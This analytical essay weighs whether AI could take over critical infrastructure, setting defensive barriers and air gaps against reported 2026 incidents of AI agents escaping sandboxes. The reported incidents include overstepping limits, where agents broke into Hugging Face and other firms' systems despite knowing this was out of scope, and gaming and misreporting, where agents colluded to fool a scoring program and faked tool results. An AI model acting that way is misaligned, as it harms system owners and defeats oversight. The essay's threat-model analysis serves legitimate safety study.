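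Relying on several barriers works only if they fail separately and the attackers don't help one another. A shared administrator password can open several barriers at once, and copies of one AI could tell each other what they had tried.

### How many mistakes it would take

In the Tom's Guide article *Bill Gates warned everyone that AI could cause a billion deaths*, David Linthicum, an expert on AI, cloud computing and security, said that an AI could do this only if it controlled infrastructure, weapons, supply chains or biological systems and could act without people. He said this would require "massive integration failures", poor governance and deliberate misuse. He thought it conceivable but unrealistic at present, because people would first have to make "many bad decisions".

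People who expect society to hand over access would agree with nearly all of this, and Linthicum doesn't say why such decisions should be rare. He also says he mostly fears "AI in the hands of the incompetent". He recommends narrow permissions, isolation, monitoring and human approval for risky actions, which would protect the utility well if its managers adopted them.

Gomstyn and Jonker are more confident in their review of AI films for IBM. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it has an interest in describing the problem as one that such products can solve. They object that film villains can run any code and use any networked resource, whereas real developers can restrict an AI to a list of approved functions or run it on isolated hardware. They quote Ben Gelman of Sophos, another security vendor, who thinks Skynet would have been easy to switch off if it had no outgoing connections.

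But the military built Skynet to command its weapons, and Skynet could not have done that without a connection to them. Gomstyn and Jonker also suggest that geofencing, an electronic boundary that a robot can't cross, could have kept Ava in the house in *Ex Machina*. Gelman argues that such a boundary is part of the hardware, and that an AI can't rewrite a circuit board by writing a program. This is a good argument for the float switch, but it is less convincing about Ava, who escapes because Caleb has access to the security system and changes it for her. A geofence would have stopped her only if he could not switch it off.

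Academic sceptics rely less on barriers. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, comes closest to doing so in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). According to Georgia Tech, he argues that AI is not a single, uniform being, and that a data centre could not take control without a power supply, the infrastructure to maintain itself, and robots or something similar to act for it. His colleague Jon Lindsay is just as doubtful, but for other reasons. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Lindsay puts the chance that a single system will soon exceed people at every kind of thinking close to zero, and thinks that companies and defence contractors profit from exaggerating it. If he is right, no such AI will ever test the barriers, but his argument gives no reason to think they would hold against one.

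### Defenders who use the same AI

Defenders can use AI too, with some advantages over attackers. A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, while an outsider often has to work from the finished product. A utility can decide which machines are on its network, how they connect and what they record. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists this control over the "digital terrain" among the defender's advantages, along with the time that attacks take.

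In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, Bruce Schneier imagines that within ten years every compiler (the tool that turns code into a working program) will find flaws automatically, and developers will fix them before release. He also thought that time was on the defenders' side for now, but that was before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

MalwareTech finds some reassurance in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model reputed to be the best at hacking. The model took over an entire simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 of the 32 necessary steps on average. The network was vulnerable by design and had no security software and no one defending it. MalwareTech estimates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000 in computing, enough to hire several human intruders instead.

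The test is good evidence that full control of a network was still hard for that model, but weak evidence about future attackers. The model's success rate was still rising when the computing budget ran out, and developers have released stronger models since. A network with real defences would have been harder to take over, though the test doesn't show how much harder.

The main objection to the claim that defenders have the advantage is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. The telephone company Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 report on data breaches. They took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. They had completely fixed only 26 per cent of the critical flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38 per cent. Attackers can now exploit a flaw within hours instead of months,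 according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

Better tools for finding flaws could even lengthen the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that the typical organisation in Verizon's data faced about 50 per cent more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier. It also describes flaw-reporting schemes that closed because they could not deal with the backlog, including one for cURL, a widely used program for transferring data.

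Verizon's figures cover organisations in general, but pumps and breakers are probably slower to patch than office computers. *SoK* quotes a finding that energy and water operators have only "limited windows" for taking systems offline. The imaginary utility can restart the clerk's laptop over lunch, but it may have to wait to update the pump controller until a night when the tank is full and an engineer is free. If the maker no longer supports that controller, there may be no update to install.

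AI could help with some of this by writing and testing fixes, but someone still has to decide when the pump can stop. MalwareTech doesn't expect AI to solve the defenders' problems. An attacking AI needs to reach one goal and can usually tell whether a step worked, while a defending AI has to work out from many alerts where the intruder is and what he has taken, without interrupting the business. MalwareTech prefers separate passwords, narrow permissions and segmentation because they work however fast the attacker is.

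### When the guards are missing

Ordinary criminals and foreign states often get into guarded systems. Verizon's report covers over 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of the cases began with a software vulnerability and 13 per cent with stolen or misused credentials. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in the use of vulnerabilities more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI.

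The July 2026 attacks on American water systems show how few barriers there can be. Paganini reports that they hit more than 100 systems. Many of the controllers connected directly to the internet through a cellular modem, with no firewall. At such a utility, an intruder can reach the controller without going through the office laptop, the segmentation or the bastion host. Officials suspect Iran but have not formally blamed it. Federal agencies have also warned that attackers are using AI-assisted scripts to find vulnerable Siemens controllers, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*.

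The towns that described the attacks kept their water flowing. In Braham, Minnesota, workers noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the affected system and restored it from a backup within 90 minutes. The town's water tower usually holds enough drinking water for two days. Plymouth, also in Minnesota, disconnected the controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and ran the equipment by hand. These cases, from ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), support the practitioners' claim that gaining access is only the first step of an attack. But the attackers had already reached the controllers, and the towns relied on alert staff, a backup and stored water.

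Defenders of this view can say that the missing barriers are cheap and well understood. *CISA and USCG Identify Areas for Cyber Hygiene Improvement* (2025), from WaterISAC, the water industry's security information centre, called many of the weaknesses CISA found "low hanging fruit". But they have remained common, partly because local governments have to fix them. Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, wrote after the July attacks that "the threat is geopolitical, while the defense is municipal", and that many small towns have no security staff.

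A more careful version of the view is that small waterworks are easy targets but the systems that matter most are much better guarded. That is plausible, because their owners have more money and more to lose. But the fact that intruders have never seized everything at once does not show this, since hardly any of them have wanted to. A criminal who has encrypted a company's files can collect a ransom without touching the power grid. MalwareTech expects most attackers who meet good defences to give up and look for an easier target. Such defences therefore protect against thieves, who can get their money elsewhere, but an AI that needed one particular system would have a reason to keep trying.

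## What AI agents have reached without permission

Some AI agents have already kept trying after the permitted route failed. During 2026, several companies reported that agents they were testing had entered other people's systems, and a few published detailed accounts. These reports are the best evidence so far on the first two steps of the premise, which are connecting to the outside and using that connection to enter systems that belong to others.

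### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its most capable models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, requires each agent to exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag". The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no internet access, but they could download software packages through an internal company service. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, says the company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part.

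From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet, where they found credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets in Hugging Face's live system. They took full control of at least one machine, copied four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. It took them under 13 hours to get from one worker to administrator access on several clusters of machines. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from that weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

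Some barriers held. One agent obtained a worker's temporary credentials, but they let it read only that worker and the machine the worker ran on. Another agent altered a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached the live product.

The agents also reached four public services besides Hugging Face, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026). OpenAI's report describes two such cases in detail. In one, agents kept stolen credentials in a customer's account on a file-storage platform. In the other, they reached a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal. OpenAI found no sign in either case that the agents had compromised the provider's own platform.

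### Why they attacked

OpenAI gave three outside investigators access to the agents' records. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave notes for one another through the package service, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

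Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not be used in the way the test required. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for a way to make a false solution look genuine. Early accounts, including Fortune (2026), said the agents went to Hugging Face to find answers to the test, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

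The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat, because OpenAI had not set up the check they were trying to get around. They could apparently have passed by submitting the flags they had already generated.

The agents were not trying to gain power over people on either reading, but METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part.

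This is also the closest real counterpart to the copies of Sable. Hundreds of agents, most of them apparently running on one model, divided up work and shared stolen credentials for five days. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The people in charge of detecting intrusions at OpenAI didn't understand the messages. But these agents could all use the same package service, and agents working for ten thousand separate companies would first need a similar shared channel.

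The agents' attempts at concealment were less impressive. METR found faked tool results in 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 per cent. The fakes it saw were small trials. When agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. These agents left their developers tens of thousands of messages, whereas the treacherous turn requires an AI that hides from its developers.

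METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and read most of the transcripts using AI tools, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It did not assess the safeguards at either company, so the account of the security failures comes from OpenAI.

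### Who stopped the attack

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then the attack had weakened because many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

On 19 July, 11 days after the agents first reached the internet, OpenAI received the alert that led it to them. The alert was about a further intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems. Agents running on another unreleased model had found keys left behind by the earlier agents, used them to regain administrator access, and eventually controlled one of the company's cloud clusters. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 20 July, they realised that they and Hugging Face were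 probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had received several warnings before that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own timeline shows how this happened. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the package service had failed, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the flaw and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July, but agents got out through a different flaw the next day.

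In the earlier calculation of repeated escape attempts, an AI that was caught got no more attempts. At OpenAI, people noticed the agents' activity three times in about six weeks, and each time testing continued or soon resumed. The incident therefore supports the first view's claim that an AI can find its own way out, but these agents had more chances than a stricter operator would have allowed.

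### Anthropic's tests, where the internet was open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), identifies six runs in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The models were supposed to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. They were told they had no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other and left the connection open. The filters Anthropic applies to its released models were off.

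Four of the runs, all with Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real and continued.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the library's security system removed it. One of those 15 systems belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

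The targets were poorly defended. Anthropic says its models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and did not exploit complex vulnerabilities. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed anything. Intrusion detection, a large part of the third view, was therefore missing or had failed at both.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, doesn't measure how likely an agent with an open connection is to break into something. Anthropic selected runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, but it doesn't say how many had an open connection, or how many involved a task that gave Claude a reason to look outside.

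A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

In the same assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of its original explanation. In July, it had said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were biased towards that conclusion. To test this, researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm,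 but it hardly changed what it did and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt.

The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and is unsure how well they predict behaviour outside a simulation. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

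Anthropic gave the models a connection by mistake, which completed the first step of the premise. This resembles the second view, except that nobody decided to connect them. The models then took the second step themselves, although it required much less skill than it did at Hugging Face.

### When the connection was deliberate

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8 per cent of runs).

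Four OpenAI incidents from June are harder to dismiss than cases in which a model was told to hack with its safeguards off, because the tasks were more ordinary. UA.News' *OpenAI reported four cases of its models bypassing restrictions*, relaying Ars Technica, describes a model that was looking for historical statistics on hospital beds. When a government statistics site refused it access, it got past the site's permission checks and saved data that was not public. Another model, which needed five figures from a research dashboard, downloaded five private tables containing 147,451 rows and still got all five answers wrong.

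In the third case, a model spent test cryptocurrency from someone else's wallet. In the fourth, a model looking for public trade statistics got around limits on the kinds of web requests it could make. The four cases differ greatly in seriousness. Test currency has no value, and the trade statistics were public.

OpenAI's report describes an even simpler case from 8 May, in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to internet files it could not access. It tried to get them by breaking through the package service, but failed. The spreadsheet, the faulty ExploitGym tasks and one of Anthropic's cases all involved agents that could not finish their work by permitted means. These cases suggest that a badly designed task can lead an agent to attack a barrier even when nobody has mentioned hacking.

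In September, a model in an OpenAI training run got onto the open web from an environment that was supposed to be offline, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI discovered this only afterwards, according to Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet*. The model gained a connection, which is the first step, but it did not break into the chatbot's system, because the chatbot was open to the public.

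Lists of escapes often include two earlier cases. ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) reports that in March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found a model trying to mine cryptocurrency after it had connected to an outside server without authorisation. In April, according to the same article, Anthropic's Mythos emailed a researcher to say it was on the internet. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) explains that the testers had instructed the model to try to get out. The case is therefore evidence of ability rather than of a spontaneous escape, though the model also published details of its escape online.

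### Blocked requests and unclear reports

The security company NewCore blocked 31 requests for company data, including email, calendars and code, that two Grok Bot agents made over five days without their owners' approval. Grok Bot is an assistant from xAI that can connect to a company's mail and files. One employee had told the agent four times in an afternoon not to perform recurring tasks. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* reports that NewCore routed its employees' agents through a gateway where a person had to approve each request.

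xAI attributed the requests to a background feature that is on by default. So a supplier's design choice caused the agents to ask for data, much as the second view predicts, and a simple barrier kept them from getting it, as the third would predict. NewCore developed the gateway, so it has an interest in publicising its success, but the example does show that a barrier outside the agent can work even if the agent ignores instructions.

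Two other reports from that autumn are hard to classify. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an AI agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and obtained personal data. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through another company's software. If people directed these agents, the cases are evidence of what attackers can do with AI, but not evidence that an AI would break in on its own initiative.

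There are probably many smaller incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. But developers look for such behaviour mainly in their own tests, so the known cases may not represent what agents do in ordinary offices.

### Tests on simulated networks

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the testers choose the target and can repeat the attempt. In AISI's 32-step test, described earlier, Claude Mythos Preview took over the simulated company network in three of ten attempts. AISI later reported that the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts.

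Ten attempts are too few to measure improvement precisely. If nine of twenty attempts succeed, chance alone would put six or more of the successes in the second ten about 18 per cent of the time. Even a real doubling of the success rate might reflect only a small gain in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each step 96.3 per cent of the time would complete all of them in about 30 per cent of attempts, because 0.963³² is about 0.3. To succeed in 60 per cent of attempts, it would need to complete each step 98.4 per cent of the time.

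No one was defending the network in AISI's test. By the same arithmetic, a defender with a 5 per cent chance of noticing and removing the intruder at each step would miss it through all 32 steps about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²). That would cut the model's overall success rate from 60 per cent to about 12 per cent. A real defender might do better or worse, and the test can't show which.

In September, AISI reported another test, this time of an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The environment was simulated, so the attacks harmed nobody. The increase is worrying because such attacks require both ability and a readiness to exceed the task, but results from this simulation don't show how often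 the model would succeed against a guarded company.

### Comparing the cases

The table shows how much help the agents had in the main cases. "Hardened" means the target had working defences suited to what it held.

| Case | Internet access at the start | Human error that opened the way | Hardened target | View it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | No | Partly: OpenAI resumed testing after earlier break-ins, and users had exposed credentials | Partly: it detected the attack, but had exploitable flaws | First |
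| Anthropic's first three incidents | Yes, by mistake | Yes: wrong test set-up | No, judging by the basic methods that worked | Second, for the connection |
| Anthropic's January incident | Yes, by mistake | Yes: wrong test set-up | Not reported | Second, for the connection |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Yes, on purpose | None reported | Not reported | Second, for the connection |
| OpenAI's data-gathering cases, June | Yes, with restrictions | Not reported | Partly: two sites had access controls that failed | First |
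| OpenAI's training run, September | No | Not reported | No break-in at the other end | First, for the connection only |
| Grok Bot | Yes, as part of the product | None reported; the feature was on by default | Yes: the gateway blocked every request | Second for the requests, third for the result |
| AISI's 32-step network | Not needed: the network was simulated | Weaknesses were deliberate | No | First, but weakly |

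The Hugging Face intrusion is the strongest case for the first view. The agents began without a connection, found previously unknown flaws and got deep into the systems of a working technology company, though they also used credentials that people had left in public. In most of the other real intrusions, the agents had a connection from the start, so the second view better describes how those intrusions began.

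This evidence weakens the third view but doesn't refute it. The view doesn't require keeping every intruder out, and Hugging Face expelled the agents within about three days, before any change reached its product. But the agents had administrator access by then, and they weren't trying to destroy anything. An intruder that was could have done a lot of damage in that time.

All of this supports the weak reading of the premise, which is hard to deny after 2026. The strong reading requires an agent to control many well-guarded systems at once. None of these agents did that, and none took over a pump, a power grid or a weapon.

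### A test that could decide between the views

A better test would use a copy of a well-run organisation's network, with up-to-date software, narrow permissions, segmentation, and staff who watch for intruders and are allowed to disconnect machines. The agent would start in a sandbox without internet access, with an ordinary task that it could not finish by permitted means. Testers would record how often it tried to break out, how far it got and how soon the staff noticed.

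Frequent takeovers of defended networks by successive models, without help from anyone's mistake, would favour the first view, while rare success at even the first barrier would favour the third. Testers could then repeat the exercise with connections that employees had approved for convenience. A much higher success rate would favour the second view, because it would show that the permissions had caused the increase.

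The test would need many runs. If an agent failed all ten attempts, its real success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, since an agent with that rate fails ten times in a row about one time in twenty. To lower that limit to 1 per cent with the same confidence, testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

To establish the strong reading of the assumption, testers would have to have agents attack many differently built networks at the same time, let the defenders warn one another, and count how many networks the agents still held after the first alarm. Even a 100 per cent success rate against a single network would not be enough.

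## Whether an air gap keeps a system out of reach

The agents that attacked Hugging Face never had to cross an air gap, cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan said in a speech, according to Computertrends' Czech report *Firma řízená agenty*. OpenAI had relied on an "internet off" setting on shared cloud computers instead of unplugging a cable. The incident therefore doesn't show whether an AI can get into systems with no connection at all. If it can't, the second step of the premise fails for those systems, so it matters how many there are.

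### What each kind of separation rules out

The strictest kind of air gap, which ITPro's *What is an air gap and why do security teams use them?* calls a total physical air gap, keeps the hardware unconnected and physically away from any device with an internet connection. At the imaginary water utility, even an ordinary air gap would prevent live remote control, because nobody elsewhere could send the pump a command, see what happens and try again. It wouldn't stop a harmful file from arriving on the engineer's memory stick.

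A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that physically lets data flow in only one direction. The utility could replace the engineer's firewall rule with a diode that sends the tank levels out to its email agent. A mistake in the rule might let the agent send commands as well, but no command can come back through the diode. A diode that carries data inwards, such as one that feeds outside reports to a classified network, keeps secrets in but still lets harmful files through.

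A firewall blocks only the traffic that its rules refuse, and only while it works properly. Some suppliers' "logical" air gaps rely on firewalls, and IBM also describes a "cloud" air gap, which is a backup copy held by an online provider. Forrester's *Thinking Ransomware Defense* compares some companies' backup systems to a drawbridge, because staff join two networks a few times a day to move data and then separate them. If they do this three times a day for ten minutes each time, the networks are apart 98 per cent of the time, but a harmful program that can wait will still get across within hours.

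### The case against relying on air gaps

A controls engineer writing in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM in the early 2010s called the air gap a myth. The engineer agreed that anyone can unplug the cable between a control system and the office. But then a consultant sends new control logic to fix a fault that keeps stopping production, a supplier issues a security update, and the laboratory has a better recipe for the product. The staff can't ignore all of these, so somebody carries the files in on a memory stick or a laptop. The company has then replaced its network connection with several routes that are harder to manage and just as open to infection.

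The article quotes Sean McGurk, who had run the US government's national cybersecurity centre. He said that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, his colleagues had never found a control network that was separate from the business network. They found 11 direct connections on average, and as many as 250 in extreme cases. A director at Siemens, which makes control equipment, said the completely isolated control system "is history", and the company had stopped recommending air gaps in its security notices.

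McGurk's figures are strong evidence that real separation was rare in private industry, although they are more than a decade old. The argument about memory sticks is weaker than its author thinks, because he uses "air gap" to mean complete isolation from the outside world. Under the US government's definition, a system still has an air gap if an engineer carries files in by hand. Malware could infect the system, but an intruder couldn't operate it remotely.

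Infection through hand-carried devices seems to be a growing problem. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey on industrial security by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. In 2026, 24 per cent of respondents named removable media as an entry point for attacks, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The category includes engineers' laptops and suppliers' drives as well as memory sticks. Over the same year, protection against this route fell from fourth to seventh among respondents' spending priorities.

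Air gaps are also expensive. Microsoft points out that a separate network needs its own servers, switches and management tools, and enough capacity for its busiest day, even though most of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. Administrators can't maintain its software from a central office. Staff lose time moving information between machines, and some use private email instead. The network may miss security patches, and its owners may neglect basic precautions because they feel safe.

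Microsoft thinks an air gap is worth these drawbacks for classified military networks and nuclear power plants, but not for governments in general. It sells cloud services, so it has an interest in customers staying connected. Its examples also apply much more to an office than to a pump controller, which has no email to read and whose workload hardly changes from day to day.

### The case for disconnecting anyway

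The novelist Robin Sloan takes the opposite view in *The Galactica option* (2026), naming his proposal after the starship in *Battlestar Galactica* whose commander forbids networked computers. He knows that people can carry malware across an air gap. But he doubts that most things need to be online, including refrigerators, electricity substations and his own car, and he suspects that people connected many of them merely because they could.

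Sloan says an air gap improves security "by about 1000X" but gives no basis for the figure, so it is best treated as a guess. It would be right only if at most one successful attack in a thousand used a route that survives disconnection, such as a memory stick. In the SANS survey, 44 per cent of respondents named devices reachable from the internet as an entry point, less than twice the share that named removable media. These percentages count respondents, not attacks, so they can't be used to calculate the true factor, but they suggest that a thousand is too high for attackers who can get people to carry devices across the gap. The factor could be higher against an AI that can't do this.

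Six months later, an attack on French supermarkets partly tested Sloan's other claim. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers switched refrigeration systems in hundreds of stores to defrost mode, which heats them. Censys, a company that scans the internet, could see 1,825 control panels of one affected type in France that day and 537 three days later, a fall of 71 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France* (2026). Panels running old and new software versions disappeared at about the same rate, so the owners were taking controllers off the internet instead of updating them.

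This suggests that many of the controllers could do without a public connection, at least for a few days. It is less clear whether they can stay offline. IPinfo's *France's Supermarket Fridges Were Vulnerable Online for Months* (2026) reports that France's cybersecurity agency advised stores to check their insurance terms before cutting off the data that refrigeration contractors receive. Some owners may also have put the panels behind a firewall instead of disconnecting them, and the two look the same from outside.

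Vaughan would disconnect much less than Sloan. He wants to take systems off the public internet only if their takeover could endanger lives on a large scale. These include power grids, waterworks, air traffic control, emergency dispatch and the command of weapons. Private lines would link the sites that have to communicate. Vaughan answers the objection about cost by noting that energy companies own so much spare optical fibre that they rent it out. A small waterworks, however, is unlikely to own any.

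A cheaper option is to disconnect only in an emergency. In May 2026, CISA asked operators of critical infrastructure to plan for running cut off from other networks for weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Duncan Greatwood, who runs a security company, objected that attackers often get in long before anyone declares a crisis, and that isolation alone won't stop them. That is true, but isolation would end their live control, so an AI outside would have to rely on programs it had already left inside.

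### Stuxnet

The standard example of an attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) that researchers discovered in 2010. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* explains that it travelled on USB drives. Its makers designed it for one industrial control system, and its target was Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges (Sloan says Fordo, another Iranian site, but the usual account names Natanz). The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

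The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The estimate is indirect, because the group based it on instructions in the worm's code and on inspectors' records showing that Iran had replaced about that many machines within a few months. Centrifuges of this type also often broke down without sabotage.

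The attack took a lot of preparation. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm together, first mapping the plant's computers and then testing the worm on real centrifuges of the same kind. Neither government has officially confirmed this. The makers could not steer the worm directly inside the plant, so they had to put the information it needed into the program beforehand.

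People carried the Stuxnet worm across an air gap, and an AI would need people to do the same for its program. They would not have to be accomplices, because an AI could infect a contractor's laptop over the internet and wait for him to take it to work. This might get the program across, provided that somebody regularly brought equipment in and nobody checked it properly.

The preparation would be harder without help. An AI might steal a plant's drawings from a supplier's network, but it couldn't set up a row of centrifuges for a test unless people or robots did the work. It could run a simulation instead, but it might get some detail of the real plant wrong and discover the mistake much later or not at all.

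The AI itself would also stay outside, because the computers in a pumping station or enrichment plant couldn't run a very large model. It could send in a much smaller model, which would handle surprises better than an ordinary worm but would be less capable than the AI that sent it.

An air gap also slows an attacker down. If each of the roughly 17,000 recorded events in the Hugging Face attack had depended on the result of the one before, and an engineer had carried data in and out once a month, the attack would have taken about 1,400 years. In practice, a worm can try many things on one visit, but only those its maker thought of in advance, while an intruder with a live connection can respond to what it finds.

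Stuxnet damaged part of one plant after a long effort, probably by two governments. It therefore supports the weak reading of the premise, even for isolated systems. For the strong reading to hold, an attacker would need similar success at many plants with different equipment, and someone to carry the program into each one.

### Signals that leak from isolated computers

Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a nearby receiver can sometimes pick up. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an instrument across the room jumped each time an American cipher machine scrambled a letter. Engineers then listened to a working army cipher centre from about 80 feet away and recovered about three-quarters of its messages within a few hours, according to Hindustan Times. US intelligence agencies still shield their most secret rooms against this kind of leak, and staff need an official's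 approval to take a phone inside.

The cipher machines leaked without any tampering, but most modern laboratory demonstrations need malicious software already running on the isolated computer to make some part of it emit a signal. They also need a receiver nearby, often within a few metres, and they transmit data slowly. An AI could use this method only if it had already crossed the air gap in some other way and controlled a device near the computer.

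The faster demonstrations send something like 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a second to send, and a page of text perhaps 16 seconds. The trillion-weight model described earlier is a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and would take about 250 years. So a password could leak from an isolated laboratory this way, but a large model could not. Even at a thousand times the speed, the model would take three months, and the receiver would have to stay in range throughout.

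These signals mostly carry information out. To control a machine remotely, an attacker also has to get commands in, and a pump controller without a radio, microphone or camera has few ways to receive them.

### Counting what is exposed

Several groups have counted industrial equipment that can be reached from the internet, though nobody has counted the world's isolated systems. Their scanners send a short message to one internet address after another, using the same protocols, or message formats, that the equipment uses. When a device answers, the scanner records the reply, which often includes the maker and the software version.

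The totals differ widely. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives an average of about 134,000 exposed hosts (devices or computers that answer at an internet address) in early 2026, roughly 4 per cent more than in 2024. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports about 180,000 a month during 2025, based on scans by the security company Bitsight. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) reports 68,243 devices in the records of Shodan, a search engine for connected equipment.

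Much of the difference comes from the method. Umbelino searched for 15 protocols, and so did Rodda and Mavroudis, but their lists differed. About half of Umbelino's total came from two protocols, one of which is used to manage large commercial buildings and wasn't on Rodda and Mavroudis's list. Umbelino also counted each address that answered during a month, so a modem whose address changed could count more than once. Some of the devices are decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. SecurityWeek describes a study that found about 150,000 devices using 17 protocols and concluded that up to a quarter might be decoys. If a quarter of the hosts in Censys's figure were decoys, about 100,000 real ones would remain.

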